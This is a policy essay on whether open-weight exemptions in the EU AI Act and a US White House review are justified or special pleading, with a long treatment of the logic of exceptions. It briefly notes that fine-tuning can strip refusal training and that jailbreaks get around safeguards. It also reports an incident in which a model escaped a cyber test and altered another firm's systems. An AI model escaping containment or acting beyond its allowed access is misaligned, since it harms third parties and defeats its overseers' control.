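# Open-Weight Exemptions in AI Regulation: Justified Distinction or Special Pleading?

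## Open weights, closed models and the charge of a double standard

Open-weight exemptions in AI rules free developers from a duty if they let anyone download their models. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its obligations, although The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. In the United States, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models, the most capable new ones, leaves out open-weight models from US companies. Developers that keep comparable models on their own servers get no such relief, which critics call a double standard. Defenders reply that publishing a model changes what its developer can do and what the public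 gains, and that rules should account for both.

### What weights are

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and automatically adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the outputs come closer to the ones the developer wants. The weights then hold what the model has learned. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, lists other things that determine performance besides the weights, including the model's architecture, training data and training procedure. But anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power has a working model.

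Running a large open-weight model can take less hardware than one might think. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model, which has 816 billion weights and was published in October 2026, running on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. By contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the result of that spending for almost nothing.

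### What a developer can still do after release

A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner. People use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through a machine the company controls, which gives the developer most of its power after release. The company can filter requests and answers, keep logs and search them for abuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, and close accounts. If a fault turns up, it can correct the model for every user at once, go back to an earlier version, or switch the model off.

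Almost none of these safeguards remain once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can also be used to undo it. Filters are even easier to remove, because they are separate software that a downloader can leave out.

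Developers also cannot take back a model once they have released its weights, although they can open a closed model at any time. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA cites the case to show how little control a developer keeps. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but users may not switch to it.

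The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Users jailbreak closed models by finding wordings that get around the safeguards, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which can weaken safeguards even though the developer keeps the weights. Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, were already offering it through their own platforms. Each of these hosts can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can. The hosts therefore have some of the control that Meta gave up, but only over users who go through them.

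### Open-weight, open-source and the steps between

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) used the phrase for Muse Glimmer, a family of Meta models small enough to run on a laptop. In software, the term has the narrower meaning that the source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves such licences, has extended the idea to AI with a definition that requires the training code and a detailed account of the training data as well as the weights.

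Few well-known models come close to that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of the data. A person who downloads one of these models can run and alter it, but cannot rebuild it or see what went into it. The distinction matters legally because an exemption for "open-source" models covers different models from an exemption for models with public weights.

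Openness also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. The first covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The next three cover models available only through an app, through an API, or through an API that allows fine-tuning. The fifth is downloadable weights. The sixth adds data and code but restricts use, and the seventh is the release of everything without restriction.

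Models from late 2026 show how much "open" releases can differ. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, describes its coding model Ergo as "fully open-weights", and the weights can be downloaded, but under Amazon's own licence. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), the licence lets people run, modify and redistribute Ergo free of charge within an acceptable use policy, but a company with group revenue above $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer Ergo as a service. Open-source licences may not discriminate between users or fields of use, so terms like these would disqualify Ergo as open source. Meta's Muse Spark Open also has a custom licence, with limited commercial terms that let many developers, but not all, use it for free.

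Olmicro is the most open of the three releases and by far the weakest. It is a set of five small models from Ai2, an American research institute, the largest of which has 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the publication of the training data, the training code, the evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that researchers can follow how the models learned.

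Timing also complicates the distinction between open and closed models, because a company decides whether to open each version separately and can do so late. The Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. GLM-5.3 was therefore a closed model for a while. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends considering this kind of staged release. Meta offered version 1.1 of its Muse Spark model only through an API, then published the weights of version 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), which it calls Muse Spark Open. When it launched version 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish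 that version's weights.

### The duties at stake

AI regulation can place several kinds of duty on a developer. Six matter here, and publishing a model's weights affects some of them much more than others.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe the model, its training, its limits and its test results for regulators or for companies that build on it | Nothing prevents the developer from writing the same documents |
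| Testing before release | Look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before outsiders get access | The test still comes first, but has to allow for altered versions of the model |
| Securing the weights | Protect the files against theft and leaks | There is no secret left to protect |
| Monitoring use | Watch for misuse and act on it | The developer loses sight of users; hosts see only their own customers |
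| Reporting incidents | Tell an authority when the model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm | The developer has no logs of outside use and depends on what others tell it |
| Withdrawal | Restrict, correct or switch off a model that proves dangerous | The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies |

Testers of a closed model can examine the product as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that testing an open-weight model is harder, because testers have to estimate the most that a skilled and well-funded outsider could get the model to do by fine-tuning it.

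Security matters for open-weight models too, until their weights are published. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and did so in mid-October. If someone had stolen them in September and testing had then led Meta to cancel the release, the thief would still have had the model.

Some incidents also happen without any involvement from users. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing and altered another company's internal systems. It got out because of a mistake in the set-up by Irregular, the outside firm running the test. Meta could have reported such an event whether or not it later released the weights.

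### The charge and three answers to it

Lighter rules for open-weight models would trouble few people if those models were much weaker than closed ones, but the gap is now modest, though its size depends on the measure. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In Amazon's comparison, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a public coding test, against 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private coding tasks, however, Opus scored 85.3% and Kimi 58.6%.

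Suppose a rule requires developers to test a model because a model that capable could help someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen. The model is equally capable whether its weights sit on a company's server or on a public website, so exempting open-weight models looks like a double standard, especially since published weights can't be recalled. Before Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, MacCarthy argued that it made no sense to excuse that model from the rigorous testing that Muse Spark 1.1 should get merely because Meta planned to publish it. Meta did test version 1.2 under its own safety framework and reported that it met the thresholds for release, but MacCarthy objects to leaving such models out of independent review. The exemption is special pleading if open release makes no relevant difference that would justify an exception to a rule one otherwise accepts.

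Commentators hold three views on how strictly to regulate open-weight models compared with closed ones. MacCarthy wants companies to have the same obligation to reduce risk whether or not they publish their weights. Others want lighter treatment for open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, for instance, proposes a "safe harbor" for them, a legal term for protection from liability or penalties under set conditions. Tse and colleagues want stricter treatment for open-weight models at the frontier than for closed ones. Their framework, written with a company that publishes weights itself, recommends that a capability count as dangerous at a lower level if the developer plans to release the weights.

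## When an exception to a rule is special pleading

Fallacy Files' *Special Pleading*, an entry in an online guide to bad arguments, describes special pleading as claiming an exception to a rule because of a characteristic that has no bearing on the rule. It uses guide dogs to illustrate a justified exception. Restaurants that ban animals let blind people bring guide dogs, because without the dog a blind person might not be able to eat there. A customer who merely dislikes leaving his spaniel at home has no comparable reason for an exception.

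### What the term means

The term "special pleading" probably comes from English common law. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Siris, describes how the two sides in a lawsuit exchanged formal pleas until one could not continue under the rules. The court then decided the issue at the point where they had stopped. The rules grew so intricate that litigants had to hire a specialist, the special pleader, and could still lose on a technicality. By about the mid-nineteenth century, writers were using the phrase for slippery argument in general, according to Palomar College's *Special Pleading*, which mentions Francis Bowen's *Treatise on Logic* (1864) as an early case.

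The term "special pleading" still has several meanings. Some older books apply it to one-sided argument, which is what any advocate produces. The textbook *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument* applies it to slanted wording, as in Bertrand Russell's joke, "I am firm; you are stubborn; he is pig-headed." The meaning that matters for regulation is the unjustified exception. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Bradley Dowden treats special pleading as a form of inconsistency in which a person applies a general principle to various situations but not to one that interests him, even though it properly applies there too. Dowden's example is a man who supports investigations into police corruption because he holds that everyone must help the police. When officers ask him about robberies in his own building, he claims to know nothing.

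Dowden lists the double standard separately from special pleading. A double standard is a way of treating people, so an employer has one if men need 70 percent on a hiring test and women need 80, even if nobody argues for the difference. Special pleading is a way of arguing for an exception, so it starts when somebody defends the higher mark, for instance by pointing out that women often have to look after children.

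Both ideas depend on the principle that we should treat like cases alike unless a relevant difference separates them. *Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a companion to legal philosophy, links this principle to Aristotle, who thought of equality as proportional. In his version, we should also treat unlike cases differently, so the principle can support an exception as well as count against one. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare made a related point about moral language, which he called universalizability. Anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case is committed to the same judgment about every case with the same relevant features. A driver who thinks he may speed because his passenger is bleeding to death must accept that a stranger in the same situation may speed too.

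### The form of the argument

Fallacy Files, citing T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, writes special pleading out as a pattern. Adapted to legal duties, it looks like this:

1. Everything with property C bears duty D.
2. x has property C.
3. x also has property P.
4. Therefore x does not bear duty D.

Taken literally, the conclusion contradicts the first two lines, because if everything with C bears duty D, so does x. Anyone who wants the exception therefore has to narrow line 1 to "everything with C bears duty D unless it has P." The argument is special pleading if its defender cannot justify the exception for P.

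The Siris post questions whether special pleading is a distinct fallacy. In an example it takes from the Nizkor Project, another online list of fallacies, Barbara has murdered Bill and accepts that all murderers deserve punishment, but asks for an exception because she would not like prison. If she still believes the rule has no exceptions, she is contradicting herself. If she thinks her dislike of prison is a good reason for one, that reason is irrelevant, since nobody likes prison. In other cases the person may just be wrong, which is not a fallacy. Logicians already have names for contradiction and irrelevance, so the term "special pleading" may add only an insinuation about the speaker's motives.

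This is a good objection to using the label on its own. A critic who uses it should be able to explain what is wrong with the exception. Dowden quotes the philosopher Thomas Schwartz, who makes a similar point. Schwartz says the hard part is showing that the conditions for a fallacy are met, and that clear criteria for doing so are more useful than a list of fallacy names.

### Five tests

The five tests used here combine the definitions above with the principle of like treatment and legal writing on how laws sort people into classes. No single author sets out all five. Each test checks for a different way that "unless it has P" can go wrong. Logically Fallacious' *How to Spot the Special Pleading Fallacy in Arguments*, a popular checklist, includes tests similar to two of them, relevance and consistency.

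To pass the relevance test, P has to bear on the reason for the duty or supply a weightier reason against applying it. A police car on a closed test track can ignore the speed limit because there is nobody to hit, so the reason for the limit is gone. A guide dog may shed as much hair in a restaurant as any other dog, so the reason for banning dogs still applies, but a blind person's need to eat there matters more. Exceptions of this second kind are harder to defend because they require comparing how much is at stake on each side.

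Fit matters because lawmakers seldom exempt P itself. They exempt a category that officials can recognise, such as vehicles with flashing lights, and hope that it roughly matches P. The usual terms for a mismatch come from *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, a 1949 law review article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, which compares the people a law covers with the people who cause the problem it is meant to solve. A law is under-inclusive if it leaves out some who cause the problem, as when an exemption is too broad, and over-inclusive if it burdens some who don't, as when an exemption is too narrow.

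Another of the Nizkor Project's examples shows poor fit. Bill and Jill come home from a full day at the office and find that their dog has knocked over the plants and spread dirt across the carpet. Bill tells Jill to clean it up because he has worked all day and is tired. His tiredness is a relevant reason for not wanting to clean, but Jill has worked all day too, so it can't explain why only he should be exempt.

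Consistency requires anyone defending the exception to accept it wherever P occurs, even when that is inconvenient. In 2004 the head of a police union in Suffolk County, New York, said that officers who stop other officers or their families for traffic offences should extend them a "professional courtesy". Fallacy Files parodies this by arguing that, because police officers sometimes have to shoot suspects, nobody should charge their relatives with murder, as a courtesy. The parody is a little unfair, since a courtesy could reasonably cover only minor offences. It would be fairer to ask whether the union would let nurses or tax inspectors excuse one another's families in the same way.

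The scope test is for exceptions that also cover duties P does not undercut. A blind customer may bring a dog into the restaurant but still has to pay the bill. In legislation, it is easy to extend an exception too far because one clause can lift several duties at once. If an AI law frees a developer from both documentation and testing, each exemption needs its own justification.

The completeness test covers everything else that sets x apart. P is rarely the only difference, and some of the others may be reasons for a stricter duty. Dowden's entry on suppressed evidence describes a speaker who praises his company's purchase of a computer because it runs the right programs, will arrive quickly and costs much less than the budget allowed. He leaves out that the company bought it from his brother-in-law for 30 percent more than it would have cost elsewhere. Even if every reason he gives is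 true, the omission is misleading, and a defender of an exemption can mislead in the same way by listing only the differences that favour it.

A rule's categories never fit its purpose perfectly, and US courts tolerate a good deal of mismatch. In *Railway Express*, the Supreme Court considered a New York City ordinance that banned advertising on commercial vehicles to reduce distractions to drivers. The ordinance let owners advertise their own businesses, although a bakery's advertisement is just as distracting on the bakery's van as on somebody else's truck. The Court upheld the ordinance because the classification was rationally related to a legitimate end. Justia's *Traditional Equal Protection* describes a similarly wide power to create classes for taxation. Judges in such cases decide only whether the legislature was allowed to draw the line, so an exemption can survive in court and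 still be poorly justified. Critics can still learn from the courts' tolerance, because officials need categories they can apply quickly, and some mismatch is acceptable for that purpose.

### Ambulances and officials' cars

Suppose a city limits traffic to 50 kilometres an hour because faster cars kill more people. It exempts ambulances answering emergency calls and the cars of senior officials, who say they do important public work.

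| Test | Ambulance answering an emergency call | Official's car |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Speeding still endangers people, but a few minutes can save the patient | Punctual meetings seldom matter more than the safety of people on the road |
| Fit | The exemption leaves out ambulances driving back empty | The exemption covers officials' trivial trips and nobody else's urgent ones |
| Consistency | Defenders would readily accept the same exception for fire engines | Defenders would have to accept it for surgeons, teachers and anyone else with important work |
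| Scope | The emergency excuses speeding but not drunk driving | Even a truly urgent meeting would not excuse drunk driving |
| Completeness | Driving fast through traffic brings dangers of its own, which sirens and driver training reduce | Officials who never have to obey the limit have less reason to set it sensibly |

Fallacy Files draws a similar distinction for police speeding. On-duty officers in official vehicles may break the speed limit to chase criminals or answer emergency calls, but off-duty officers in private cars and officers' relatives have no more reason to speed than anyone else.

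The officials' exemption could be repaired by exempting urgent trips to protect life instead. A mayor racing to a flooded district to order an evacuation has a strong reason to speed, but the reason is the flood, not her office. The repaired exemption would cover that trip but not her routine ones. It would also seem to cover a private driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. The city might still refuse to exempt him in advance, because he has no siren and no training in driving at speed, and instead let a court excuse him afterwards. His lack of a siren and training would be a relevant difference between him and the ambulance crew, even though both are trying to save a life.

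### What the charge does not cover

Defenders of a bad exemption may have their facts wrong. Suppose the city also exempts a private ambulance company because councillors believe it carries emergency patients, when it only drives people to routine appointments. Their argument has a false premise, but it isn't special pleading, because the exception would be justified if they were right about the facts. The remedy is to show them the company's records. If they read the records and still cite emergencies, the charge of special pleading becomes fair. Similarly, someone who wants lighter rules for open-weight models because he thinks they are far weaker than closed ones may be out of date, but he isn't applying a double standard.

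Motives are weak evidence as well. In an example from Dowden, Samantha is a paid lobbyist for a candidate named Anderson and will get a good job if he wins. A listener who concludes that her advice to vote for Anderson must be bad is making a mistake, because the quality of the advice depends on Anderson's qualifications. Dowden does think that interests are sometimes relevant. If the plan for a shopping center next to the Johnson estate came from Johnson himself, who would profit from it, a planning commission can reasonably insist on independent verification before it approves the plan. A company's interest in an exemption is likewise a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it doesn't show whether that evidence is sound.

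Legislators vote for the same clause for different reasons, and some vote for it only to get something else. The resulting law is a compromise, not an argument, so it cannot contain a fallacy. The charge of special pleading applies to the reasons people give for the law, for example in debates or official explanations. The need for compromise also doesn't justify the exemption. Dowden counts mistaking an explanation for an excuse as a fallacy. If rural members would have blocked a speed law that applied to tractors, that explains why the law exempts tractors, but it doesn't show that tractors should be allowed to go faster. It might still be a good reason to vote for the bill, since a law with a bad exception can be better than no law.

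Sometimes lawmakers avoid an explicit exception by changing a definition. The city could define "vehicle" to exclude officials' cars. Line 2 of the pattern would then be false for those cars, so they would need no exception, but they would be as dangerous to pedestrians as before. Dowden calls the same move in ordinary conversation the No True Scotsman fallacy. In the example, Smith says that all Scotsmen are loyal and brave. When Jones mentions a Scotsman whose commanding officer arrested him for running from the enemy, Smith replies that the man wasn't a true Scotsman.

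Every legal definition excludes something. A speed limit for motor vehicles rightly excludes joggers, because they pose little danger to others. Whether an exclusion is justified depends on whether the reason for the duty also applies to what is excluded. An AI law that covers only closed models therefore needs the same justification as one that covers all models and then exempts those with public weights.

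Critics of exemptions can make the opposite mistake, called the fallacy of accident or sweeping generalization, by applying a general rule to a case that is a justified exception. An exercise in *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument* describes someone who has closed a street to traffic after a major accident and therefore refuses to let an ambulance through. In Dowden's example, a man demands that Dwayne keep his promise to return a borrowed knife, because he wants to attack his neighbours with it. Treating every case the same therefore needs a defence too, since it can be as wrong as making an unjustified exception.

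### Whether "treat like cases alike" is empty

All five tests assume that we can tell which cases are alike. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of equality doesn't help with this. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, we would have to treat everybody the same. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and to know which respects those are, we already need a rule for how to treat people. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person in turn, and the principle reduces to the circular advice to treat people alike if the rule requires treating them alike. Westen also thought the principle caused confusion, and he wanted lawyers to stop using it.

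Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, agreed that Westen's analysis was convincing for at least some decisions under the US Constitution's equal protection clause, because judges had to bring in values from outside the idea of equality to reach them. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), replied that rules are also empty by Westen's standard. The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Consider one law against hanging the governor in effigy and another against hanging the governor. Either kind of hanging could express a political opinion and harms the governor's interests, and the amendment's words don't settle which of these features should count. Burton thinks that lawyers find both cases easy because they compare them with clearer ones. Hanging an effigy is more like giving a speech against the governor, and hanging the governor is more like any other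 murder. So lawyers need comparisons to apply rules, and some standard to make comparisons. Burton concluded that they should keep both, and that a method of analysis that rejects both must be faulty.

Westen is right that the principle cannot decide a case by itself, and Burton admits that it is "no small problem" to find the grounds on which two cases count as alike. For exemptions, those grounds have to come from the purpose of the duty. Two cars are alike for a speed limit if the reason for the limit applies equally to both. In 1974 the United States introduced a national limit of 55 miles an hour, mainly to save fuel during the oil crisis. If electric cars had been common, they would have had a strong claim to an exemption. They have no such claim under a limit meant to prevent deaths, because they hit people just as hard as other cars do.

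Two people can therefore agree on the facts about an exemption and still disagree about whether it is special pleading, because they disagree about the purpose of the duty. They need to settle that before they can apply the tests. Many duties also have more than one purpose. If a speed limit exists to save both fuel and lives, the fuel reason doesn't apply to an electric car, but its driver still has to obey the limit for safety.

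### Who has to prove what

Some philosophers hold that justice includes a presumption of equality: people should be treated the same until somebody shows a difference between them. Aristotle's formula contains no such presumption, so supporters of equal and unequal treatment must both make their case. The charge of special pleading does not depend on which view is right. Someone who claims an exception to a rule he otherwise accepts has already granted that the rule applies in general, so he must identify a difference and show why it matters.

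But Dowden also puts the burden of proof on anyone who accuses another person of fallacious reasoning. A critic who sees a double standard in two cars facing different rules has to show more than that difference. The critic has to show, for example, that the officials' reason has nothing to do with road safety, or that it applies equally to people who get no exemption.

Often neither side can prove much. If nobody has counted the crashes that officials' cars cause, the lack of evidence doesn't show that their speeding is safe or that it is dangerous. Dowden calls either inference an appeal to ignorance. The city still has to decide whether to keep the exemption while somebody collects the figures. That decision should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be and whether the city could undo it. Wrongly keeping the exemption could kill a pedestrian, which is worse than making an official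 late and cannot be undone.

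## What the exemptions say

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has four provisions that favour open-source releases. In the United States, one exemption is in an unpublished White House framework for reviewing models before release. Another was in an export rule that the government abandoned before companies had to comply. California and New York regulate the most capable models but do not exempt those with open weights.

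### Open-source systems and components in the EU

The AI Act treats a model separately from an AI system, which is a product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, or high-risk systems, such as the program that ranks applicants. It also does not cover systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must let people know that they are talking to a machine. The exemption therefore removes hardly any duties. The developer of an open-source spam filter gains very little from it, because the developer of a commercial one has almost no duties under the Act either.

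A company that builds a high-risk system needs to understand the parts it gets from others, so Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the necessary information, technical access and help. Anyone who publishes a tool or component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless it is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. A volunteer who maintains a program for cleaning data, for example, need not sign an agreement with every medical-device company that uses it. In recital 89, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law, they encourage such developers to document their work anyway.

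### The exemption for general-purpose models

Large language models have their own exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, explains how it interprets the exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and lawmakers use the total used in training as a rough measure of capability. The Act has a further category for the most advanced models, "models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

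| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
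| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption frees developers of open models from some paperwork and from appointing a representative. Below the systemic-risk threshold, developers of open and closed models alike have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, so the exemption makes no difference to either. Above the threshold, both groups have the same duties.

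In recital 102, legislators gave two reasons for the exemption. Open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They are also already transparent if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use.

Transparency better justifies the exemption from giving documentation to companies that build on a model than the exemption from giving it to the authorities. Those companies need to know what the model can do, where it fails and how to connect it to their own software, and an open-source developer has to publish roughly that to qualify for the exemption. The authorities can ask the developer of a closed model for more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists energy consumption, which can't be worked out from a model's weights, along with the training process, the data used for training and testing, and the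 computing resources.

Legislators kept the copyright policy and the training-data summary compulsory because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law. The same reasoning seems to support keeping the duty to document how the developer trained and tested the model.

Transparency is also a poor reason for waiving the requirement for a representative, whose job is to keep the developer's documentation and deal with the authorities on its behalf. Much of that job disappears if there is no documentation to keep. But the copyright duties remain, and an American or Chinese developer of an exempt model doesn't need anyone in the EU to answer for them. The recital's first reason, innovation, would be a better justification, since a small project might keep its model out of Europe rather than pay for a representative.

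### Licences and monetisation

To qualify, a developer has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If the licence leaves out any of these rights, the European Commission does not consider it free and open-source. It gives several examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- a requirement for further permission once a service has more than a certain number of users
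- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Some prominent open-weight models would fail this test. Amazon's Ergo would fail because larger companies need a separate agreement to offer it as a service. Meta's Muse Spark Open probably would too, because not every developer can use it for free. If training either model took more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer would have the full set of duties whatever its licence.

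Developers can still attach some conditions. They can require users to credit them, or to share modified versions on the same terms. They can verify who downloads the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on dangerous uses. In one paragraph the Commission wants no restrictions on use except those on attribution and onward distribution. In a later one it accepts proportionate, objective safety terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph is more specific, so a narrow ban on uses such as designing weapons would probably be acceptable.

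The exemption also requires that the developer not monetise the model, whether by charging for downloads or by other means. The Commission says monetisation includes offering the model free to academics but charging businesses, or making it available only on the developer's own website and showing advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no money from it. A developer may still sell optional support, extensions or a premium version if the basic model remains free. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of business in EU law, do not count as monetisation.

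These criteria do not separate models by risk. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models, one under a free licence and the other under a licence that requires any business with more than a million customers to pay. Only the model with the free licence is exempt. But a criminal can download either model and is unlikely to care about the commercial terms. The public also learns as much about one model as the other, so the transparency reason for the exemption applies equally to both.

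The payment rule can work against safety. Charging ten euros per download would probably reduce the number of copies in circulation, but a developer who does so loses the exemption. One who gives the weights to everyone and earns millions from optional support keeps the exemption.

The criteria fit the innovation reason much better. A start-up can build a business on a freely licensed model without worrying that it will owe the developer money once it grows. A line drawn by licence terms would be hard to defend if the exemption lifted safety duties. The poor fit with risk matters less for documentation, because the documents are not mainly meant to prevent misuse.

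### Where the EU exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models classified as having systemic risk. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than that figure suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

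A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the developer's software works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

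6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the estimate. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute works out to about a third of the threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most mathematics and coding problems. Under a free licence, a model like V3 would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it, while a weaker model that took enough computing to cross the threshold would lose it. Closed models trained efficiently also escape the systemic-risk duties, so this is a weakness of the threshold rather than favouritism towards open weights.

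People who modify a model seldom take on its developer's duties. The European Commission treats them as providers, the AI Act's term for those responsible for a model, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to stop it from refusing requests takes far less computing than that.

According to recital 112 of the Act, early notification is especially important when a developer plans to release a model with systemic risk as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release.

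The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but those with models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned high-risk systems and did not change the exemption in Article 53(2). The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the licence and monetisation criteria differently.

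### The White House review

President Trump set up the American review in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not mention open or closed weights. Trump told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". He gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

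The administration finished the framework by the deadline but has not made it public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August, and outsiders know its contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* cites several such people, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

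The framework therefore excludes open models through its definition. Trump's order tests only for cyber capability, which does not depend on whether a developer will publish the model's weights. Excluding open models by definition needs as good a reason as an explicit exemption would.

Developers of open-weight models avoid the requirements of a government review. During the review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. The review could also delay a release by up to 30 days. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

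Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes the Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system". Ji thinks a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided its model was a national security risk, so an exemption from the review is still worth having.

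The definition is hard to apply because the review takes place before the developer has released the model beyond a small circle. Every model under review is therefore closed, and officials have to rely on what the developer plans to do with it. A company could announce an open release, avoid the review and then decide not to release the weights. Companies do leave such decisions late, as Meta did with version 1.3 of Muse Spark.

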